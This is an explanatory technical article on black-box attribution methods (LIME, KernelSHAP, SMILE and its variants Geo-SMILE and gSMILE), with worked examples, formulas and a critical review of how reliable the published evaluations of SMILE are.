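# SMILE and Related Black-Box Explanation Methods: How They Work and How Reliable They Are for Generative AI

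## What is a local model-agnostic explanation?

A local model-agnostic explanation describes why a machine-learning model gave one output for one input, using only the model's answers to queries. It usually takes the form of a list of scores, which researchers call attributions. For example, if a model rates a film review as positive, the explanation gives each word in the review a score that is supposed to show how much that word raised or lowered the rating. Researchers call the model a black box because the method doesn't use its internals.

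Users of text generators often have no choice but to use a model-agnostic method. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, point out that most high-performing large language models (the text generators behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) are proprietary and accessible only through closed interfaces. A lawyer who asks such a model about a contract can see the contract and the answer, but not how the model got from one to the other. To test whether a clause affected the answer, the lawyer can delete it and ask again. Such a deliberate change is called a perturbation. The methods described below all make many perturbations and record how the output changes.

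A local explanation accounts for a model's output on one input, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over its whole range of inputs. For example, "terrible" may be the most influential word across thousands of reviews, yet it explains nothing about the output for a review that does not contain it. A model-agnostic method works on any model that accepts queries. Model-specific methods rely on the internal workings of one type of model, such as its gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers inside the network. These methods can give deeper insight, but they work only on the models they fit and require access to the internals.

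The best-known local model-agnostic method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which dates from 2016. It remains widely used because it is simple and general, according to *LIME-LLM* (2026). *Explaining Black Boxes with a SMILE* (Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues, 2023) presents SMILE (Statistical Model-agnostic Interpretability with Local Explanations), which follows LIME's steps but measures closeness with distances between distributions. A later extension, gSMILE, scores the words of a prompt given to a generative model.

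### How LIME works

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built LIME on this idea in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME fits a simple model, called the local surrogate, to imitate the black box on altered versions of the input, and takes the attributions from the surrogate.

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise. For text these are the distinct words. (For an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.) The black box may work with quite different features internally.
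2. Draw random masks. A mask is a list of ones and zeros saying which parts to keep and which to remove. In LIME's default code for text, which Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe in detail, the program first picks how many words to remove, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. If "good" occurs ten times and the mask removes it, all ten go. The default is 5,000 masks.
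3. Query the black box on each masked input and record a number. For a classifier, the number is the probability of the class under study.
4. Give each masked input a locality weight, which is larger the closer the masked input is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients to the recorded numbers. The coefficient of each part is its attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

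$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the input to explain, $f$ is the black box, and $G$ is the family of permitted surrogates, in practice linear models. The symbol $g$ stands for one candidate from that family and $\xi(x)$ for the winner. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

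In this sum, $z'$ is a mask and $z$ is the text that remains after masking. The surrogate's prediction $g(z')$ is a constant plus the coefficients of the words the mask keeps. The locality weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance between the original and altered inputs and $\sigma$ is a width that the user must choose. For text, $D$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. A small $\sigma$ makes the fit depend almost entirely on inputs with few deletions. Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose $\sigma$, though the choice can matter a good deal. In one of their examples, a word's coefficient is negative at one width and positive at a larger one.

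The last term, $\Omega(g)$, is the complexity penalty. For text it is zero if at most $K$ words have non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise, so it limits the explanation to $K$ words. Finding the exact optimum under this limit is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose the $K$ words with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. They then fit the coefficients of those words by weighted least squares.

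Suppose, for example, that a sentiment model receives "good film overall" and scores every masked version as 0.3 + 0.5·good + 0.1·film + 0·overall, where each word equals 1 if present and 0 if absent. Three words allow eight masks, so sampling is unnecessary. The last column gives the locality weights under LIME's default settings for text.

| Mask (good, film, overall) | Masked input | Model's score | Locality weight |
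|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | good film overall | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 0 | good film | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 1, 0, 1 | good overall | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| 0, 1, 1 | film overall | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| 1, 0, 0 | good | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 0, 1, 0 | film | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 0, 0, 1 | overall | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 0, 0, 0 | (empty) | 0.3 | 0.0003 |

The table contains four pairs of rows that differ only in "good", and in each pair the row with the word scores 0.5 higher. For "film" the difference is always 0.1, and for "overall" it is always 0. A linear surrogate with the constant 0.3 and the coefficients 0.5, 0.1 and 0 reproduces all eight scores, so its loss is zero whatever the locality weights. No other linear surrogate achieves that. This agrees with Mardaoui and Garreau's proof that, for large numbers of masks, a model that only detects one word gets the coefficient 1 for that word and 0 for the rest, and that the explanation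 of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations.

Real models are rarely so additive. For example, a model might return 1 for "not bad" and 0 for "not", "bad" and the empty text. If all four versions are weighted equally, the best linear surrogate has a constant of −0.25 and gives each word 0.5. It predicts 0.75 for the full phrase, where the model returned 1, and 0.25 for either word alone, where the model returned 0. The equal scores also hide the fact that neither word has any effect without the other. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. Masking also fails to explain some behaviour, such as a model labelling sepia photographs "retro", because no single patch of the image is responsible.

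LIME can still expose faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME highlighted words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The faults in both experiments were easy to recognise because the cues were obviously irrelevant, but an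 explanation that highlights a reasonable-looking word is much harder to check.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The main alternative to LIME's scores comes from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together, according to what each one adds. For attribution, the players are the parts of the input and the payoff is the model's output:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

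$F$ is the set of all parts, $S$ is any subset that leaves out part $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the parts in $S$ are present. The bracket is the change in output from adding part $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change from adding part $i$, over every order in which the input could be assembled. For "good film overall" the values are again 0.5, 0.1 and 0. For "not bad" they are 0.5 and 0.5, the same as the coefficients of the linear surrogate above. But the constant is now 0, which is the model's output for the empty text. The constant and scores therefore add up to exactly 1 for the full phrase, whereas that surrogate predicted 0.75.

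Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the model's output (counting the constant), absent parts get zero, and a part's score never falls when the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much in every combination. They also found that LIME's own regression yields Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and replaces the locality weight with

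$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

where $M$ is the number of parts and $|z'|$ is the number that the mask keeps. This is KernelSHAP. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full mask, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both. With three words, each of the other six masks gets a weight of 1/3, whereas LIME favours the masks that delete only one word. KernelSHAP and LIME thus put the same kind of question to the black box and differ in how they weigh the answers. An exact calculation needs all $2^M$ masks, so for anything but short inputs KernelSHAP also works from a sample.

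### What it means for an explanation to be reliable

An attribution can be good or bad in several ways, and the literature is not careful about the words. The easiest property to measure is surrogate fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate reproduces the black box's responses to perturbations. The usual measure is the coefficient of determination:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \bigl(f(z_j) - g(z'_j)\bigr)^2}{\sum_j \bigl(f(z_j) - \bar{f}\bigr)^2}$$

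The numerator is the sum of the surrogate's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from always guessing the average response $\bar{f}$. A perfect surrogate has an $R^2$ of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has an $R^2$ of 0. The surrogate for "good film overall" has an $R^2$ of 1, and the one for "not bad" has 0.67. A weighted version counts errors on nearby inputs more heavily.

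A high $R^2$ does not guarantee that an explanation shows what a model uses. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, then constructed an explanation that mentioned neither and relied on acceptable features such as earlier jail terms. Because features in such data are correlated, the acceptable ones can stand in for the prohibited ones, and Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can match a model's every prediction and still conceal what the model uses. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw the misleading explanation than when they saw the classifier itself. The proof does not transfer directly to LIME, because their explanation was a global set of if-then rules and LIME's random masks break up much of the correlation between the words of a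 single input. But $R^2$ still compares only outputs, and two models can reach the same outputs in different ways.

Most users want an attribution to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model relied on. They can easily mistake plausibility, which is how well the attribution matches what people expect to matter, for faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate the two with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because a sensible-looking heat map would signal a correct answer, but the highlighted words would have no connection to how the model reached that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of an explanation measure only plausibility, and that tests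 of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels either. They also think it is unproductive to ask whether or not a method is faithful, because every explanation simplifies and someone will always find a counter-example. They would rather measure how faithful a method is, perhaps for particular models, tasks or kinds of input.

Direct tests of faithfulness need a model whose workings are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues ran one by training classifiers that used at most ten features for any input and were simple enough to read. LIME recovered more than 90% of the features that these classifiers really used. That is encouraging for small classifiers, but nobody has a comparable answer key for a large language model. (Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as "locally faithful", by which they mean that the surrogate behaves like the model near the input. That is surrogate fidelity, and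 a reader of this literature has to watch for the switch.)

Two further properties concern how much the scores vary. Stability is how little an attribution changes when the input changes trivially. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, measure it by adding an irrelevant token to the end of a prompt and comparing the sets of important words before and after. They use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words the two sets share by the number that appear in either. Repeatability is how little an attribution changes when someone repeats the analysis on the same input. Dehghani and colleagues call it consistency and measure it by the spread of each word's score over ten runs. Aslansefat and colleagues call it stability and use the Jaccard index to compare the features selected in 20 runs. They cite the inconsistent results of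 LIME, which draws its masks at random, as a reason for developing SMILE.

Neither stability nor repeatability implies faithfulness. A method that always gave the whole score to the first word would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Low stability is also ambiguous, because the model may respond differently to a trivial change in the input, and then a faithful explanation should change too. Low repeatability is a clearer warning, because if two runs on the same input and output rank different words as most important, at least one is wrong.

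### What changes when the model generates text or images

LIME and KernelSHAP need a number for each masked input. A classifier supplies one, but a generator returns text or an image, so someone has to choose an output score, a rule that reduces each output to a single number. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) lists several. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. With access to these probabilities, the score can be how likely the original answer remains after the prompt has changed. Users of a closed interface may see only the finished text, in which case the score can be how similar the new answer is to the original. The choice of score partly determines what the explanation measures. For example, if the score compares meaning, a prompt word that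 affects only the tone of the answer will look unimportant, even if it changes every sentence.

Randomness is a second complication. A classifier normally returns the same probability each time it receives the same input, while a text generator usually samples its words and may answer the same prompt differently on each run. The difference between two answers may therefore reflect both the deleted word and random variation. Suppose two runs of the unchanged prompt produce answers that lie 0.2 apart on some distance measure. A deletion that moves the answer by 0.25 is then weak evidence that the word mattered. Averaging several answers per mask reduces the noise but multiplies the number of queries. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) with 5,000 samples in under three seconds on a laptop.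 With a commercial language model, the same number of masks requires 5,000 paid generations.

Long prompts make this worse. Three words allow 8 masks and twenty words allow about a million, so beyond short sentences the method samples only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. *Focus-LIME* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which state's or country's law governs a 6,000-word contract. Its experiments ran plain LIME with 1,000 masks per document on yes/no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. For a contract of that length, the regression has to estimate thousands of coefficients from a thousand observations. The explanations scored zero on a deletion test, which measures how far the model's answer shifts when the highest-ranked words are removed. The models were GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, both old by now, but a newer model would still leave the regression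 with too few observations. The difficulty of scoring free text doesn't explain the result either, since the answers were only yes or no.

One remedy is to use larger parts. Rezaee and colleagues score whole sentences, partly because they consider single tokens too noisy and ambiguous to interpret. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also begin with sentences but then split the most important ones into phrases or words. Both approaches need fewer queries but give a coarser explanation for most of the prompt.

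## How does SMILE work, and what have its tests on prediction models shown?

SMILE follows LIME's procedure but changes two steps. It queries the black box at a small cloud of points around each altered input and averages the outputs, whereas LIME queries it only once per altered input. SMILE also measures the distance between two clouds rather than directly between the original and altered inputs. Aslansefat and colleagues hoped that comparing regions instead of single points would make explanations more consistent and less sensitive to sudden jumps in the model's output.

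For numeric input, such as a row in a table, the algorithm has six steps and uses Gaussian distributions (bell curves).

1. Draw $N$ altered inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from a Gaussian centred on the original input $x$, with variance $s_1^2$.
2. Around each $x_i$, draw $M$ further points from a Gaussian with a variance $s_2^2$ that is usually smaller. Draw a similar cloud around $x$ itself.
3. Query the black box at all $M$ points around $x_i$ and average the answers.
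4. Measure the distance $WD_i$ between the cloud around $x_i$ and the cloud around $x$.
5. Turn the distance into a locality weight, $w_i = \exp(-WD_i^2/\sigma^2)$.
6. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the averaged answers from the $x_i$. Its coefficients are the attributions.

Suppose a bank's model returns 1 (approve) for incomes above 50,000 and 0 (reject) for the rest, and the applicant earns 49,000. For an altered input with an income of 52,000, LIME would record 1. If the small clouds have a standard deviation of 2,000, about 84% of the points around 52,000 lie above the threshold, so SMILE would record 0.84. At 49,000, it would record 0.31, although the model returns 0. The averaging turns the model's sudden jump into a gradual slope. It also multiplies the number of queries, because 1,000 altered inputs with ten points each require 10,000.

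### Distances between distributions

SMILE's distances all start from the empirical cumulative distribution function, or ECDF. The ECDF of a sample gives, for each number $t$, the share of the sample that is at or below $t$. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the ECDFs of two samples, the Wasserstein distance is the area between their curves, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap:

$$WD = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |F_1(t) - F_2(t)|\,dt \qquad\qquad KS = \max_t |F_1(t) - F_2(t)|$$

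The Wasserstein distance is also the smallest average distance that points must move to turn one sample into the other. Turning {1, 2, 3} into {2, 3, 4} moves each point by 1, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 1/3, because the shares of the two samples at or below any number differ by at most 1/3. Turning {1, 2, 3} into {11, 12, 13} moves each point by 10, so the Wasserstein distance is 10. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 1, its maximum, because the share at or below $t = 3$ is 1 for the first sample and 0 for the second, and it would stay at 1 if the second sample were even farther away.

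The locality weights depend on both the distance and $\sigma$:

| Sample compared with {1, 2, 3} | Distance | Weight at σ = 1 | Weight at σ = 5 | Weight at σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 3, 4} | Wasserstein, 1 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| {11, 12, 13} | Wasserstein, 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| {2, 3, 4} | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, 1/3 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| {11, 12, 13} | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, 1 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

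With the Wasserstein distance and σ = 1, the far sample has almost no influence on the fit. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance and σ = 5, the near and far samples count almost equally, so the fit is barely local. A user who switches distances therefore has to choose σ again, and Aslansefat and colleagues give no rule for doing so.

A small σ also makes the fit less certain, because only a few altered inputs influence it. *GLIME* (2023) gives a number of samples large enough to bring LIME's coefficients close to their long-run values. This number grows in proportion to $e^{4/\sigma^2}$, so reducing σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. It is an upper bound, and LIME may need far fewer samples in practice.

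### The version for images

For images, SMILE uses masks to switch patches off, as LIME does, because small random changes to every pixel would not show which part of an image mattered. The patches with the largest coefficients are the explanation. Aslansefat and colleagues describe no second cloud and no averaging for images, so the only difference from LIME is the locality weight.

LIME computes that weight from the masks alone, so switching off any one patch reduces it by the same amount. SMILE instead compares the altered image with the original. *From Machine Learning to Generative AI*, a set of seminar slides on SMILE, gives this as a reason to expect more accurate results, since images contain more information than masks.

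It is less clear whether the extra information helps, because it can make an altered image's weight depend on how dark the switched-off patch was, which may have nothing to do with that patch's importance to the model. Suppose that an image has four equal patches with brightness 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, that switching a patch off paints it black (0), and that the distance compares brightness values. Switching off the black patch changes nothing, so the Wasserstein distance is 0. Switching off the white patch gives a distance of 0.25. The regression then gives the second altered image less weight, although both images have exactly one patch switched off.

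### Does the statistical distance change anything?

For numerical inputs, the statistical distance amounts to the ordinary distance between the points. Aslansefat and colleagues do not derive this, but it follows from their two sampling formulas. The clouds around $x$ and $x_i$ are Gaussians with the same variance, so the second is the first shifted by $|x - x_i|$. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is therefore exactly $|x - x_i|$, which is 3,000 in the loan example, whatever the size of the clouds. As $M$ grows, SMILE's weight approaches $\exp(-(x - x_i)^2/\sigma^2)$, which is LIME's weight with the ordinary distance. With a small $M$, the measured distance is the ordinary one plus sampling noise.

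The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the same clouds is $2\Phi(|x - x_i|/2s_2) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This distance levels off at 1 but rises with $|x - x_i|$, so it ranks the altered inputs in the same order. With several features, the order can change. For example, adding up one distance per feature gives the sum of the absolute differences instead of the straight-line distance.

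Any gain would then have to come from averaging the predictions. But the effect of averaging is also familiar. Take one numerical feature, many samples and no complexity penalty. Multiplying the Gaussian that generates the $x_i$ by the Gaussian-shaped weight gives another Gaussian, with a variance $v$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{v} = \frac{1}{s_1^2} + \frac{2}{\sigma^2}$$

The regression coefficient equals the average slope of the model over a Gaussian centred on $x$, with variance $v$ without averaging and $v + s_2^2$ with averaging. So in the long run, SMILE returns what LIME would return with a somewhat wider neighbourhood. Both variances follow from Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussians. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) uses the same lemma to prove that a LIME variant with Gaussian perturbations gives, on average,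 the same explanation as averaging a model's gradients at noisy copies of the input.

If $s_1$ is 4,000, $s_2$ is 2,000 and σ is about 5,700, SMILE's coefficient for the loan applicant is 0.11 per thousand of income, while LIME's with the same σ is 0.13. LIME also gives 0.11 if σ rises to about 9,800. A wider neighbourhood may well be better for an applicant so close to the threshold, but the user can get one by raising σ in LIME. Averaging could still reduce the random variation between runs, but Aslansefat and colleagues do not report the experiment needed to show this, in which LIME would get the same total number of queries as SMILE.

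This derivation assumes that the distance compares inputs with inputs, but their paper is not entirely clear on this. The main text describes two sets of sampled inputs. However, the list of steps takes the distance between the perturbed data and the predictions from the next step, and the definition of $F_2$ mentions class labels. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026), a thesis on the method, also describes comparisons between distributions of input data but has a caption in which SMILE builds its surrogates "on distributional shifts". If the distance included predictions, the altered inputs that changed the output most would get the lowest weights, so the most informative cases would influence the regression least. Comparing inputs makes more sense, and Aslansefat explicitly adopts this approach in later work on geographic data.

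An experiment on three-dimensional shapes also suggests that the choice of distance matters little. *Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE* (Ahmadi, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024) examined how PointNet, a neural network that classifies objects from sets of points in space, recognised an aeroplane. The researchers grouped the points into clusters and switched clusters on and off with 1,000 masks. LIME and SMILE produced identical heat maps. With 32 clusters, the weighted R² was 0.529 for LIME and 0.536 for SMILE with the Wasserstein distance. When the researchers added a small ball of points at various places on the aeroplane, the average overlap between the important clusters before and after was 0.78 for both methods.

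The best weighted R² in that experiment, 0.539, came from a version of SMILE with the Anderson–Darling distance, which is especially sensitive to the tails of a distribution. Ahmadi and colleagues recommend this version, partly because its errors are tiny and σ hardly affects it. But this may be because every mask has the same weight, 10⁻⁸. In their table, the version's weighted squared error with 64 and with 128 clusters is exactly 10⁻⁸ times its unweighted squared error, as equal weights of that size would produce. If so, the regression was equivalent to an unweighted one, and the best-fitting version of SMILE made no use of distance.

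### The original tests

Aslansefat and colleagues compared SMILE with LIME and SHAP (explanations based on Shapley values) in several small experiments. One used an imaginary sickness score that depends on fever and cough but not congestion. SMILE and SHAP matched people's judgements, giving fever and cough positive values and congestion zero. LIME gave negative values to all three.

LIME's value for congestion is a small mistake, but its values for fever and cough are easier to defend. In the original version of this experiment, the score is 2 for a patient with both symptoms, 5 for a patient with only one and 0 for a patient with neither. Removing either symptom from a patient with both raises the score from 2 to 5, so a negative value correctly describes the model close to that patient. A linear surrogate gives each symptom −3 if it is fitted without the no-symptom case and +1 if all four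 combinations count equally, so the sign depends on the width of the neighbourhood. Agreement with people's judgements measures how plausible an explanation is.

A test of repeatability used a known function of five features:

$$f(x) = 5x_4 + 5x_5 + 20(x_3 - 0.05)^2 + 10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2)$$

Aslansefat and colleagues used each method to explain the same point 20 times and compared the selected features. They report that SMILE, SHAP and BayLIME (a Bayesian version of LIME) gave stable results, while LIME and S-LIME (a version that adds samples until the ranking settles) were somewhat unstable. They give no numbers in the text, and the caption of the figure panel they cite describes a different experiment.

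The result for S-LIME is surprising because *S-LIME* (2021) reports perfect agreement at every position in the ranking on almost the same function. The function in that paper has $5.2x_4$ where the SMILE paper has $5x_4$. If Aslansefat and colleagues ran the printed version, the last two features matter equally and there is no correct order between them.

Two experiments used COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. In the first, the model relied on race, and SMILE, LIME and SHAP all ranked race first. SMILE also gave small values to other features, which Aslansefat and colleagues attribute to its clouds of extra points. The second experiment used a model built to fool explanation methods into highlighting an unrelated feature. The share of total attribution that went to that feature (lower is better) was 0.996 for LIME, 0.321 for SMILE and 0.249 for SHAP.

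SMILE was therefore much harder to fool than LIME, but SHAP did better still, as Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge when they report the numbers. Yet in the list of capabilities at the end of their experiments, they write that SMILE "performs better than LIME and SHAP" against such attacks, which contradicts those numbers. The numbers also come from a single manipulated model, which is too little evidence to rank SMILE and SHAP either way.

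The quantitative test on images used one photograph of a dog. It measured coverage, which is the number of highlighted dog pixels minus the number of highlighted background pixels, divided by the size of the dog. SMILE scored 0.583, and LIME and BayLIME each scored 0.508. On a second version, which accounts for the strength of the highlighting, LIME scored slightly higher than SMILE (0.0289 against 0.0282). Both versions are fair tests of an explanation only if the model used the dog's pixels to recognise it. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow would score poorly, because it would highlight the background.

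LIME took about a minute to explain the dog example, and SMILE took four to five minutes. Aslansefat and colleagues attribute the difference to the Wasserstein distance, whose running time they give as $O(n^3 \log n)$ for $n$ values, compared with $O(n)$ for the cosine distance. That running time applies to the general problem in many dimensions, but the one-dimensional formula in their paper only requires sorting the two samples, which takes about $n \log n$ steps. The times for the aeroplane example were indeed almost equal, at 17.08 seconds for SMILE and 16.75 for LIME.

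The paper appeared in the peer-reviewed magazine IEEE Software, and its conclusion claims only "modest but useful advantages" over techniques such as LIME. The clearest advantage is in the manipulated-model test. SMILE is still in development, and PyPI's *XWhy* page has version 0.0.6 of the group's Python package, from September 2026.

### Geo-SMILE

The more careful test is Mohammadi and Aslansefat's *Geo-SMILE* (2026), which adapts SMILE to models that make predictions about places. The models predict next month's crimes in 168 small areas of Hull, house prices in Seattle and demand for ride-hailing trips in Chicago. All three use XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

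Geo-SMILE explains each model twice, once by scoring ordinary predictors, such as the age of a house, and once by scoring areas. To score predictors, it masks some of them by replacing their values with the median, and leaves the locations unchanged. To score areas, it moves the observations in a few areas to the centres of other, randomly chosen areas, and leaves the predictors unchanged. For each explanation, Mohammadi and Aslansefat drew 4,000 masks, made ten slightly jittered copies of the data for each mask, and averaged the model's predictions over the copies and all the observations. The main results therefore describe the model's average behaviour across a city. They also mapped the predictors' local effects.

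Mohammadi and Aslansefat first divide each column by its standard deviation to put all columns on a common scale. They then compute the Wasserstein distance between each column's values before and after masking, and add up these distances. Apart from the jitter, an unmasked column adds nothing, and a masked column adds its average distance from the median, measured in standard deviations. The total is therefore roughly a count of the masked predictors, except that a predictor counts for less if nearly all its values equal the median, as with a yes/no feature that few houses have. Unlike the original paper, *Geo-SMILE* also gives a rule for σ, setting it to the median distance among the masks used to fit the surrogate.

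Mohammadi and Aslansefat fitted the surrogates to 60% of the masks and measured R² on masks they had not used for fitting or for choosing σ. This guards against a surrogate that merely memorises its data.

| City and outcome | Weighted R² for predictors | Weighted R² for areas |
|---|---|---|
| Hull, crimes | 0.910 (30 predictors) | 0.906 (168 areas) |
| Seattle, house prices | 0.989 (8 predictors) | 0.842 (100 groups of sales) |
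| Chicago, ride-hailing trips | 0.940 (9 predictors) | 0.844 (160 groups of census tracts) |

The results for masking predictors are more informative than those for moving areas. Moving one area changes only the predictions for the observations in it, so the effects of moving several areas add up, apart from the randomness in their destinations. A linear surrogate is therefore almost bound to fit well, and most of the remaining error must come from the random destinations and the jitter. The effects of masking several predictors may not add up, because the effect of a house's age, for example, may depend on its condition. The R² of 0.91 to 0.99 for predictors means that the averaged response to masking was close to linear.

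Mohammadi and Aslansefat ran two checks on how much SMILE's own components contribute. First, they refitted the surrogates without locality weights. The weighted R² on unseen masks changed by at most 0.007, and it rose slightly for areas in Hull. Second, they switched off the jitter for four of Seattle's eight predictors, which lowered R² from 0.989 to 0.982 and left the four top-ranked predictors in the same order. Neither check compares Geo-SMILE with LIME directly, but both results are consistent with the derivation above, in which the distance and the clouds make little difference.

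The researchers repeated each analysis with five random seeds and reported how much the coefficients varied. The average standard deviation was 0.012 for predictors in Hull. It was 0.0035 for groups of sales in Seattle, more than ten times the figure for Seattle's predictors. These numbers are hard to judge because the tables do not list the coefficients.

The stability tests are easier to interpret. In Hull, Mohammadi and Aslansefat added one neighbouring area at a time, to the north, south, east and west. The 20 highest-scoring areas before and after had an average Jaccard index of 0.925. For Seattle and Chicago, they left out a cluster of places, retrained the model and then added the cluster back for the explanation. The average index was 0.840 for Seattle and 0.865 for Chicago. The top predictors stayed the same in all three cities.

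For Hull, the results could also be compared with the judgement of one expert, who had named ten important predictors and marked parts of the city as informative before the analysis. Seven of Geo-SMILE's top ten predictors were on the expert's list, compared with about three expected by chance. Of its top 20 areas, 16 were among the 58 that the expert's markings covered, compared with about seven expected by chance. Agreement over the full ranking of areas was weak. A marked area outranked an unmarked one 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Since the reference is one person's judgement, this too is a test of plausibility.

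Mohammadi and Aslansefat chose XGBoost for Hull after screening ten types of model, partly on how well surrogates could imitate them. A linear surrogate could not capture how two neural networks responded when predictors were masked. Both networks also predicted crime less accurately than XGBoost, with R² values of 0.788 and 0.527 against 0.895, so the failure may not extend to better networks. Still, the high fidelity figures all come from XGBoost, which was selected partly because surrogates could imitate it.

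One way around the problem is to use a more flexible surrogate. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) uses XGBoost as the surrogate to examine systems that identify lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc in photographs of the retina. The surrogate's best R² was 0.85. But a surrogate made of many decision trees has no single coefficient for each part of the image, so turning it into an explanation requires a further step with its own assumptions.

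## How does SMILE explain generated text and images?

gSMILE deletes words from a prompt and measures how far each new output lies from the original one. It keeps LIME's masks, locality weights and linear surrogate, but it drops the small clouds of points that set SMILE apart from LIME. What remains of SMILE is the Wasserstein distance, which gSMILE uses twice. Distances between prompts give the locality weights, and distances between outputs give the output score.

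In *Mapping the Mind of an Instruction-based Image Editing using SMILE* (2024), Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues applied SMILE to models that edit images according to written instructions. Dehghani and colleagues followed with a version for language models in May 2025. Dehghani's master's thesis, *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, covers both.

### The algorithm for text

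Let $x$ be the original prompt and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ the model's probability distribution over all the answers it might give.

1. Split the prompt into words and make $J$ altered prompts $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_J$ by deleting some of them. Let $z_j$ be the mask of $\hat{x}_j$.
2. Query the model with every altered prompt.
3. Measure the output distance $\Delta_j$ between the answers to $x$ and $\hat{x}_j$.
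4. Measure the input distance $\delta_j$ between the two prompts and turn it into a locality weight $w_j$.
5. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the output distances from the masks.
6. Colour each word of the prompt according to its coefficient.

In symbols:

$$\delta_j = \mathrm{WMD}(x, \hat{x}_j) \qquad \Delta_j = W\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{x}_j)\bigr) \qquad w_j = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\delta_j^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

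$$\min_{\theta_0,\,\theta}\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j\,\bigl(\theta_0 + \theta^\top z_j - \Delta_j\bigr)^2$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, WMD is a version of it for texts, $\theta_0$ is the surrogate's constant, and $\theta$ holds one coefficient per word.

The descriptions of the method do not always match these formulas. The thesis's summary for language models describes deleting one word at a time, but a six-word prompt has only six such versions, and the experiments used at least 30. The same summary computes the weights from output distances instead of input distances, so the deletions that changed the answer most would count least. An unclear passage in the original SMILE paper raises the same problem. The method section of the 2025 paper has $\sigma^2$ where the formula above has $\sigma$, so a setting of 0.5 there acts like 0.25 here.

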